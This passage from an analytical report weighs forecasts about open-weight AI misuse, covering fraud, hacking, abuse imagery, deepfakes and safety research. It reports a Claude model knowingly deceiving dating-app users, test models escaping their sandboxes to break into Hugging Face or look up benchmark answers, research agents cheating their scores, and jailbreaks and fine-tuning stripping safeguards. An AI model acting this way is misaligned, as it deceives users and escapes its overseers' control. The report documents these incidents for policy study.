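| Planned mass attack, 2026 | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Unknown, probably not Gemini | Google may have prevented it |
| Political hacking, spring 2026 | Anthropic | Claude (closed) | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |
| Russian espionage, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude (closed) | More than 20 organisations targeted |
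| Chinese state-affiliated groups, 2026 | Deccan Chronicle | DeepSeek (open-weight) | Attacks more than doubled |

### Fraud

The largest fraud in these reports ran mainly on a closed model, Anthropic's Claude. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and advertised their profiles as fully human, but Claude operated about three in four of them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake personas talking to at least 25,000 users, who paid for messages with coins they bought in the app. The studio also hired some real people for video calls to reassure suspicious customers.

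Anthropic's safeguards did very little to prevent this. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation showed that anyone was being deceived or charged. In a few cases, Claude's reasoning mentioned the harm, but Claude still stayed in character.

The senators' letter contrasted LLaMA, which wrote a fake plea for money, with ChatGPT, which refused. That difference matters less than it seemed to, because refusals can stop obviously fraudulent requests, but a fraudster can usually make a request look innocent. Honest people also ask models to write flirtatious messages, customer service replies and polite reminders about money.

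Fraud also takes more than writing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse its models typically combine them with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. The dating studio also had to get past app store reviewers and collect payments, and an open model does little to help with either.

Fraudsters also use open models. SecureWorld's *The AI Industry Just Picked a Side* (2026) describes a shadow market in open models modified to remove their refusals, which criminals use for fraud and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords). The article gives no numbers, and good ones may never exist because victims rarely know which model wrote a scam message.

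The fraud prediction has partly come true. People have used open models to commit fraud, but no documented case has been on a mass scale, and the largest AI-assisted fraud on record shows that a closed model can be used for fraud on that scale. Open weights therefore seem to add little risk of fraud, and this should remain so as long as closed models can't distinguish a scammer's request from an honest one.

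### Intrusion

Hackers have used open-weight models in real attacks. Besides the Chinese state-affiliated groups, a Chinese-speaking attacker used DeepSeek's models to direct attacks on organisations in Asia, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help with hacking, a security consultant says in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

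People can use DeepSeek's models through the company's own service without downloading them. If a hacker did so, the open weights made no difference to the attack, and DeepSeek could in principle have seen the conversations and closed the account.

Many criminals went to great trouble to get closed models instead. The activist who attacked European political groups relied for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paid AI service, which belonged to Anthropic's customers. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model. Google's investigators found hackers pooling accounts to get anonymous access to the best commercial models. Even Xanthorox, an underground service that sold supposedly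 "jailbroken" AI, relied on commercial models, according to the February 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

People stole access to paid models, which few would have bothered to do if free models had been just as good for hacking. Closed models were more capable, a thief doesn't need to own or rent the hardware to run them, and the activity appears under the name of the stolen key's owner. This is fairly strong evidence against the forecast that open weights would drive a wave of intrusions between 2023 and early 2026.

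The record so far is a weaker guide to what comes next. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards than the Claude models in the cases it reported. If those safeguards hold and other companies adopt similar ones, hackers who want a current model will have a reason to choose an open one.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, is the first open model that might satisfy them. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, later got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, using simple techniques that never worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but testers at Epoch AI had similar results. GLM-5.3 refused none of their requests, even on Z.ai's own service,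 though they had described their work as a security exercise.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman, Barry et al., Epoch AI, 2026) looked at the time between a software maker publishing a fix and users receiving it. During that time, anyone can examine the fix and work out what is wrong with the version people are still using. This used to take a skilled person or special access to a leading model. GLM-5.3 did it by itself for all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each resulting attack let a web page read a file from a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest took 12 hours.

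The $1,000 does not include a lot of the preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including the cost of building a realistic test environment, and around another $100,000 on Google's Chrome browser without success. An amateur would have to repeat some of that preparation, although a criminal group could do it once and share the result. The attacks on the latest versions also depended on a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed in its 27 October release after the team reported it. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

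Closed models can do the same work. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and the company's publicly available models could also build some when their safeguards were off. Outsiders can't switch off the safeguards on Anthropic's servers, whereas Epoch AI's testers didn't have to disable anything in GLM-5.3.

Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is dangerous but unreliable. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model. Simulations can make attacks look easier than they are. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

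Cost also matters, especially to criminals who try thousands of targets. In July, AISI estimated that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The cheaper models also got less far, so the saving per successful attack would be smaller. Criminals using a stolen API key pay nothing.

The forecast that people would use open models for malware and intrusion came true. The claim that open weights let hackers do more damage than closed models would have matters more for policy, but it remains untested. Hackers seem to have got their best results with closed models until mid-2026, and GLM-5.3 has been available only since August. Open models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber ability, so more models as strong as GLM-5.3 should follow soon. The claim would be confirmed if investigators traced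 a wave of attacks to a downloaded model at a time when closed services were reliably refusing the same requests.

### Closed models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking ability of two closed models that it had made less likely to refuse. The models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that they were looking for information that would improve their test score. OpenAI reported that no customer data was compromised, and it paused some of its testing. Anthropic, Meta and Google later acknowledged that some of their closed models had also entered real outside systems during tests.

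Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and went to the police before anyone knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI took around ten days to notice the problem, according to *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya.

These incidents show that a closed model is not necessarily contained. Keeping the weights private controls who can copy a model but not what it does once its developer gives it tools and a faulty test environment. Developers can also weaken their own safeguards, and in OpenAI's case the people who had done so didn't notice the result for days.

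Nobody at OpenAI set out to attack Hugging Face, so the case is weak evidence about deliberate misuse. It can't show how often criminals would carry out such attacks, or with which models. It doesn't show that open weights are safer either. A company testing an open model before release could have the same accident, and Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. After the accident, OpenAI could stop its tests and change the environment its models ran in, which it couldn't have done for copies that others had downloaded.

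Restriction advocates can therefore keep their main argument, but it doesn't justify exempting closed models from outside supervision. Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike fits the incidents better than a rule that applies only to open weights.

### Whether defenders gained

The July incident also gave openness advocates their best example of an open model helping a defender. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked them from examining the attackers' code. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and the model helped staff investigate and contain the attack. Shen (2026) reported the story in the South China Morning Post under the headline *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, which somewhat overstates the model's role.

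Other defenders have the same trouble with closed models, because the filters that make these models less useful to hackers also block some defensive work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told SecureWorld that he still uses the older Claude Opus 4.6 because newer models increasingly refuse to process real attack material.

Security companies seem to want open models. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and Cloudflare all signed the July 2026 letter against restrictions on open weights. Graphistry, which makes investigation software, told Axios that GLM-5.2 was the first open model it would recommend for security work at close to the level of the best closed models. Cisco has released Antares, a set of open-weight models that search code for flaws. Moonshot, which removed hacking data from the training of its newest model, argues that open models help more organisations check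 their own software, including neglected old systems (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026).

A security company's signature is good evidence that open models are useful in its work, but poor evidence that they help defenders more than attackers, because the company can sell its services either way.

The largest documented gains for defenders came from closed models. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which organised the 2023 statement in favour of openness, fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026 after getting access to Claude Mythos Preview. It had fixed about 420 in the previous 14 months, the article says. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change partly to better models and partly to Mozilla's improved methods of using them.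 In November, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Cyber found another 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*.

Hugging Face's problem might be solvable without open weights. Anthropic and OpenAI already give vetted organisations access to their strongest security models, and Mishcon de Reya's lawyers recommend this kind of tiered access. But it only helps defenders who registered before the attack, and a small hospital or volunteer software project may never do so. Open models are available to everyone from the start. Mishcon de Reya also points out that some defenders can't send their data to an outside company.

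Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stopped one attack could stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, an AI risk researcher, calls this overstated in The Next Web article *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. He points out that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect people until they install the fix. Mozilla's 423 fixes made Firefox safer, but Epoch AI's study suggests that each one could also have shown attackers a flaw in the version people were still using.

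Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. Ament and colleagues think that may be too slow, and they recommend that software makers keep fixes private until users can install them. Large browser makers can probably do that, but it would be much harder for a factory or a town council whose software nobody has updated for years.

Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk here, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the latest tools. The assumption held for the defenders who got Mythos Preview months before GLM-5.3 appeared, but not for Hugging Face, which in July had weaker tools than the models attacking it.

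The forecast that open models would help defenders came true, since Hugging Face used one while under attack and security companies build on them. Whether open models help defenders more than attackers is untested. Ament and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the overall balance, and a fair comparison would have to count both the attacks that open models prevented and those they made possible. The current evidence suggests that defenders have the advantage if they have early access to strong closed models and can update quickly. For other defenders, it is far from clear that a free copy of GLM-5.3 helps them more than it helps their attackers.

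## Sexual abuse imagery, deepfakes and election disinformation

Forecasters warned that AI would make fake sexual images of real people and election disinformation much worse. They were right about the images and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about the 2024 elections. A fake sexual image can do its damage as soon as a few classmates have seen it. Election disinformation, like fraud, takes more than a convincing message, since it has to reach many voters and change their minds.

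### The warning about image generators

Stable Diffusion is probably the best-known open-weight model for generating images from text. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, trace the wide misuse of AI images to the release of models like it in 2021 and 2022. As with open language models, users can run these models privately and switch off their filters. They can also fine-tune them on pictures of one person with low-rank adaptation, the cheap method that hobbyists used on LLaMA, which lets them make any number of images of a real child.

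In June 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child protection non-profit, made the main forecast in *Generative ML and CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). They wrote that advances among open-source developers had made AI pornography so realistic that images indistinguishable from photographs were "likely to be common in the very near future". People were already using the same models to depict children. In its announcement, *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, the observatory added that this misuse would probably get worse unless many organisations intervened.

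Six months later, the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reported hundreds of known child abuse images in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. The dataset's owners later removed the images, but nobody could undo their effect on the models people had already downloaded.

### What the counts show

The best evidence comes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to remove it. In 2025 its analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse, according to its report *Harm without limits* (2026). Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives 15,036 for 2024 and 2025 together, which implies about 7,000 for 2024.

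That is a modest rise, but the material changed a lot. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while still images fell by about a third. The charity then found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that AI images were still only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts confirmed in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because analysts label an image as AI-generated only when its source or metadata shows it. They can often recognise a fake only because they know the victim and that the scene never happened. The totals also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports to them.

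The American figures look far more alarming, and journalists and senators misread them for months. Technology companies report suspected abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and these contained no information that anyone could act on.

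Riana Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that Amazon had scanned its AI training data against a database of known abuse images and reported every match under the form's single "Generative AI" checkbox. None of its 380,000 reports from the first half of 2025 involved an AI-generated image, and many probably involved no abuse image at all, because Amazon had deliberately set the scan to over-report.

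NCMEC's more useful number is the 158,000 images and videos its staff labelled as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025. Companies had flagged only about 11,000.

| Count | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Watch Foundation | 2025 | 8,029 images and videos | Items that analysts confirmed as realistic child abuse |
| NCMEC, all AI-related reports | 2025 | 1.5 million reports | Mostly Amazon's matches to known images |
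| NCMEC, staff labels | 2023–2025 | 158,000 images and videos | Files that staff judged AI-generated |
| Engadget, on Grok | 11 days, to 9 January 2026 | 23,000 images | Estimated sexualised images of children, many perhaps legal |

### How much of it comes from open models

No reliable figure seems to exist for the share of this material made with open models. A file's metadata sometimes names the model, but anyone can strip it out. NCMEC gets most of its reports from companies, which see only what passes through their own services, so it learns little about images made offline and never uploaded. The Internet Watch Foundation's analysts search the dark web forums where offenders prefer offline tools.

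The evidence those analysts see there points strongly to open models. The foundation calls them "the tool of choice for offenders". On some forums, moderators ban members who try to make abuse images with cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because a company could identify them. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 fine-tuned models, including some of identified abuse victims. Offenders could not have shared such models if they could only use AI through a company's website.

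The jump in videos also fits. Developers released several open video generators in 2025, and analysts saw offenders immediately start using them and move from still images to video. The foundation thinks the releases may have contributed to the rise, though its analysts don't record which model made each video. Closed video generators were improving at the same time, but they are of little use to offenders who fear leaving a record.

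The Stanford forecast came true. Its phrase "very near future" is vague, but by 2024 the foundation's analysts judged that 90% of the AI images they assessed on one forum were realistic enough to count as photographs under British law.

### Grok and the closed services

At the end of 2025, a closed service caused harm on a large scale. X, Elon Musk's social network, had added a feature that let users edit pictures with Grok, and they began asking it to undress people in ordinary photographs. According to The New York Times (2026), Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and at least 1.8 million of them were probably sexualised images of women.

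The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million sexualised images over 11 days, including 23,000 of children, by scaling up results from a random sample of 20,000 images (Engadget, *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*). AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that, in a separate analysis of more than 20,000 images, 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger. The 2% figure is rough because an AI model, Google's Gemini, judged the ages.

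The center's figure of 23,000 is nearly three times the Internet Watch Foundation's total for a whole year, but the two numbers measure different things. The foundation's analysts check each item against British criminal law, under which not every sexualised picture is illegal. They examined 16 images that an offender claimed to have made with Grok and found three illegal, all in the least severe category.

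Still, the episode badly weakens the idea that closed services are safe by default. Grok's users faced none of the technical obstacles of running an open model, and X supplied both the photographs and the audience. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that the chatbot's account admitted "lapses in safeguards" in early January. X restricted the feature on 14 January, though the separate Grok app could reportedly still be used to undress people in photographs. *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (AFP, 2026) adds that several countries banned Grok. Governments could put pressure on one company, which partly backed down within about two weeks. They could not have achieved this with a downloaded model.

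Much of the abuse among teenagers also seems to involve convenient apps. In Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward in 2023 after boys made or shared fake nude pictures of them using "nudify" apps, which create nude images from photographs of clothed people. In South Korea in 2024, networks on the messaging service Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units, and more than 80% of those arrested were teenagers. Some of these apps may run on open models, but their users would have no way of knowing.

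British children reported 420 suspected fakes of themselves in the first half of 2026, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. Not all of these images were made with AI.

Child abuse imagery is nevertheless the clearest confirmed harm of open release so far. The forecasters named open models as a risk before the harm became common, and offenders choose these models because they are private and can be fine-tuned on a victim, neither of which is true of a well-run closed service. The evidence is much stronger than it is for biology or hacking, and it fits what Kapoor and colleagues concluded in 2024 about fake sexual images. The evidence is weaker for sexual deepfakes of adults and classmates, because people can easily make them with Grok and nudify apps.

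### Punishing users and distributors

In 2023 Howard proposed regulating harmful uses of models rather than the models themselves. For harmful images, this means prosecuting the people who make and share them. The approach has considerable merit because it works whether the model is open or closed, and it doesn't take image generators away from the many people who use them lawfully.

In February 2025 Europol, the European Union's police agency, supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images. Investigators identified 273 suspects and made 25 arrests, but Europol said a lack of national laws on such images had made the case exceptionally hard.

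The law on AI-generated abuse images is still patchy. Britain bans making, possessing or sharing abuse images, whether or not AI made them. In the United States, 45 states have laws against AI-generated abuse images, but a federal court has ruled that the constitution may protect purely private possession. The European Union has no uniform ban, and its member governments proposed exempting personal use in the directive they are negotiating.

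In March 2026, Britain was also close to creating an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI model for generating child abuse images. This is probably the best version of the openness advocates' remedy, because a model fine-tuned to depict an abuse victim has no legitimate use, and the state can ban it without restricting the general model underneath. It is less clear whether the developer of that general model could also be liable. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) treats the possible arrest of someone who merely published an image generator as a complex legal question.

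Prosecution is limited because police have to find the offender first, and the foundation expects that many fine-tuned models circulate where it can't see them. By the time police make an arrest, the images may also have spread too widely to remove.

The Internet Watch Foundation therefore also wants compulsory testing before release (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). Testing could stop a careless release of a better video generator, but it would do nothing about the older models that offenders already have. The two remedies are compatible, but neither looks sufficient.

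### The election that AI was supposed to swing

In January 2024, with elections due in many countries, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and said AI was amplifying it. Some of the fear concerned open weights specifically. In 2019, OpenAI had held back its strongest GPT-2 models partly because people might use them to generate misinformation. When Meta released LLaMA in 2023, several news outlets reported worries about a flood of it.

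Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who also led the 2024 paper on marginal risk, predicted after LLaMA's release that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation, arguing that spreading false stories is harder than writing them. They checked their prediction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which covers every case that WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024.

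Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 election deepfakes they studied. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned one to speak to voters, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that the same content would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The best-known example was a phone message in President Biden's cloned voice that told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, for which the man responsible was fined $6 million. A human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

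Kapoor and Narayanan were assessing their own forecast, and their cases came from a single database that probably missed many. Other counts vary with their definitions, but they are also low. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites the International Panel on the Information Environment's count of 215 deceptive election deepfakes across 50 countries in 2024. *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) found that activity rose before major campaign events and confirmed 231 deepfakes around the American presidential election alone, so the worldwide figure must be incomplete.

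None of this shows that open models were responsible for the fakes that appeared. People made them with voice cloning, image generators and talking avatars, and the Knight review doesn't separate open tools from closed ones.

### Why cheap fakes didn't become mass persuasion

Ordinary editing was already an easy way to make fakes. During the American campaign, fact-checkers at the News Literacy Project found simple fakes made without AI seven times as often as AI-generated ones. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one. Someone slowed down a recording of Kamala Harris to make her sound drunk, and an Indian editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his own defeat.

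Kapoor and Narayanan think demand for misinformation matters more than supply. People mostly believe and share false stories that fit what they already think, so a crude fake is good enough, and a perfect one will rarely convince anyone else. Extra fakes compete for the attention of the same committed partisans. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this may apply best to close races in polarised countries, where both parties already reach their voters. The argument is less reassuring for a country where one side could suddenly produce far more propaganda than its rivals.

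*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation. Influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote their own side, because a hidden fake could bring lawsuits or ruin their reputation. Indonesia's Prabowo Subianto, a former general accused of human rights abuses, used AI-drawn cartoons in 2024 to look friendly. The cartoons were plainly not photographs, but they may well have helped him. If concern for reputation restrains people, anonymous groups and foreign governments have less reason to hold back.

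The forecast of mass AI disinformation did not come true in 2024, while Kapoor and Narayanan's prediction held, at least for that year. The evidence is weakest for text, the only thing LLaMA could produce. A fake video can be exposed and catalogued, but an AI-written post looks like any other, so counts of deepfakes would miss a text campaign. Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence that such a campaign persuaded voters on a large scale, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out a smaller effect.

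Deepfakes can also do political damage without fooling anyone, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can now dismiss it as AI-generated. Criminal courts are beginning to face a similar problem, since defendants can claim that real recordings of child abuse are synthetic.

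## Safety research and safeguards for open models

Openness advocates also predicted that open weights would make AI safer. They expected that researchers outside the big companies would use the weights to study and fix models, and that people building on open models would develop safeguards for them. The companies behind the July 2026 letter claimed both benefits.

### What researchers need weights for

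Users of a closed model can send it prompts through its developer's service and read the answers. That is enough for a lot of safety research, such as measuring how often a model lies under pressure or helps with a dangerous request.

With the weights, a researcher can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a prompt to an answer. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers that show, for instance, whether a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. Researchers can also use the weights to train two copies of a model on data that differ in one respect and compare their behaviour.

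In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 that needed model weights and 137 that used closed models. They sorted the work into eight kinds. Five, such as compressing a model or combining it with another, were impossible without weights. Fine-tuning and examining a model's internals mostly needed weights. Prompting did not, and it made up almost all the work in the closed-model papers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model through their service, but Miller and colleagues found that access very limited. Companies have a reason to limit it, because wider access could expose their trade secrets.

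The 258 papers came from a sample of 557 found by searching for particular open models by name, and many of the rest mentioned a model without using it. The sample therefore doesn't show that nearly half of AI research needs weights. It also covers research of every kind, not only safety.

Researchers don't always need a model's weights to run retraining experiments. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that several of the experiments showing that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training were run through companies' own fine-tuning services.

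*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models are generally unsuitable for interpretability research and for evaluating and comparing models. That seems right for interpretability but too strong for evaluation. Businesses and governments rely on closed models, so those models need to be tested, even if nobody can repeat the tests after the developer retires a version.

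### Counting the research

Nobody appears to have counted safety papers by which model they used. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, offers the closest count. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. The model labelled 2,328 of them as safety research, and their share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers. In 2023, the year Meta released Llama 2, it overtook the previous largest topic, research on making models resist inputs designed to fool them.

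The timing fits the openness forecast but also other explanations. ChatGPT had just made AI safety a much more popular subject, and interpretability researchers already had GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI released in 2019.

The figures on who did the work are better evidence. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the post tracks. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers without such links, few of whom are likely to have had special access to closed models.

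The count includes only nine papers on control, which means limiting the damage an untrustworthy model could do, and only three on biological risk. It leaves out reports and forum posts, where much of that work appears. Still, open weights may have drawn researchers towards questions they can study using weights.

### What open models have made possible

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods and tried them on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took about half an hour on a single processor. The agents could see each other's results and worked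 for up to two days. The rules barred them from training on the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.

The agents reduced all ten failures. The gains held on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after about six hours on average. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

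Across the project, the agents produced 1,601 methods, and Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of them. The most common form was resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

Without open weights, nobody outside a few companies could retrain models hundreds of times in this way. However, the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model, and two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The experiment used open models from Alibaba, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Ai2, so a company with closed models benefited from its competitors' open releases.

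Larger open models have also helped safety research. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's release of R1 with letting independent researchers do this work on a model close to the frontier.

### Whether open models are the right ones to study

Critics reply that the most worrying behaviour appears first in closed frontier models, so research on small open ones may miss it. Chen and colleagues partly agree, writing that some failures have no benchmark because they are new at the frontier or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure. Without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to improve. Other failures may appear only when a model works on a task for days, which a half-hour experiment can't reproduce. Their models are also hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters.

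In an experiment closer to the frontier, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, with only about 2,400 training examples, they raised its score on a simulated safety audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the finished Opus 4.8. This suggests that an approach tested on small open models can carry over to a model near the frontier, at least for failures that people already know how to measure. But only Anthropic could have run this experiment, because no one else had the unfinished model.

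The gap is also smaller than the objection assumes. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers online. A month earlier, OpenAI's closed models had broken into Hugging Face for much the same reason. Outside researchers could not examine OpenAI's models, but those who can afford the servers to run K3 can download it and study what happens inside it when it cheats.

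Because the lag is a few months, the objection mostly shows that research on open models comes late. That delay would matter a great deal for a failure that is catastrophic the first time it happens. For the failures seen so far, it is a drawback but not a reason to give up the research.

The prediction that open weights would advance safety research came true, since researchers have used them for work they could not have done otherwise. The bolder claim in Mozilla's 2023 statement, that openness makes AI safer, still cannot be judged true or false.

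### Safeguards for honest users

The open community's safeguards have done much better at protecting people who want an open model to behave well than at stopping people who want it to do harm.

*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a November 2024 meeting in San Francisco, surveys the available safety tools. A bank that builds a chatbot on an open model, for example, can add open filters or use a closed service such as Mistral's moderation system. However, malicious users of an open model can switch such filters off. The participants also found an obvious gap in safety tests for models that handle images or sound as well as text.

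Honest users of open models also start with less protection. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 72 models as controllers for health-care robots. The median violation rate was 72.8% for the 46 open-weight models and 23.7% for the 26 closed ones. The study covers only one setting, and model age explains some of the difference. An old version of GPT-3.5, a closed model, had a rate of 93.3%, about as bad as the worst open models.

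Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which common, harmless training data had this effect. A company that adapts an open model to its own business may therefore make it less safe without noticing.

### Safeguards against misuse

Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, and Casper and colleagues write that people have already made thousands of open text models with their safeguards disabled. Their paper is a good guide to where the two camps agree, because its 22 authors include Elizabeth Seger, who led the 2023 paper on the risks of open release, and Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on marginal risk. Casper and colleagues accept that with enough fine-tuning "safeguards for any model can be undone", so the realistic goal is to make removing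 them slow and expensive.

The most promising safeguard for open models is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. A model trained to refuse questions about viruses still has the knowledge, so an attacker only has to remove the refusal. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has to teach it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested a filter that removes documents about biological risks from training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model and greatly reduced the model's knowledge of biological risks. It also removed many harmless documents.

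O'Brien's group had to control the training data from the start, so a company's finished weights would not have been enough. This is a strong argument for the fuller openness that the Open Source Initiative wants, in which developers also share their code and information about their training data.

Filtering training data seems to work best on whole fields of science. Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that it works much less well on narrow topics or on tendencies such as toxic language or a willingness to answer harmful requests. That makes sense, because a model can pick up a tendency from a few examples, while learning a science takes a lot of text. Filtering also can't stop someone from pasting a dangerous document into the prompt.

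OpenAI's researchers found that filtering training data was ineffective on gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. Casper and colleagues suspect that results depend heavily on how a developer filters the data, but developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it is hard to work out why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

Anthropic and the company AE Studio are working on modular training. Such designs generally try to confine one kind of knowledge to a separate part of the model, so that a developer could leave that part out of a public release. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei called this work promising but gave no results. The key test is whether the released model still lacks that knowledge after an attacker fine-tunes it on dangerous material.

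### Testing for the worst case

Developers who can't prevent tampering can still test what it would achieve. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI did this by fine-tuning a copy for dangerous biology. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

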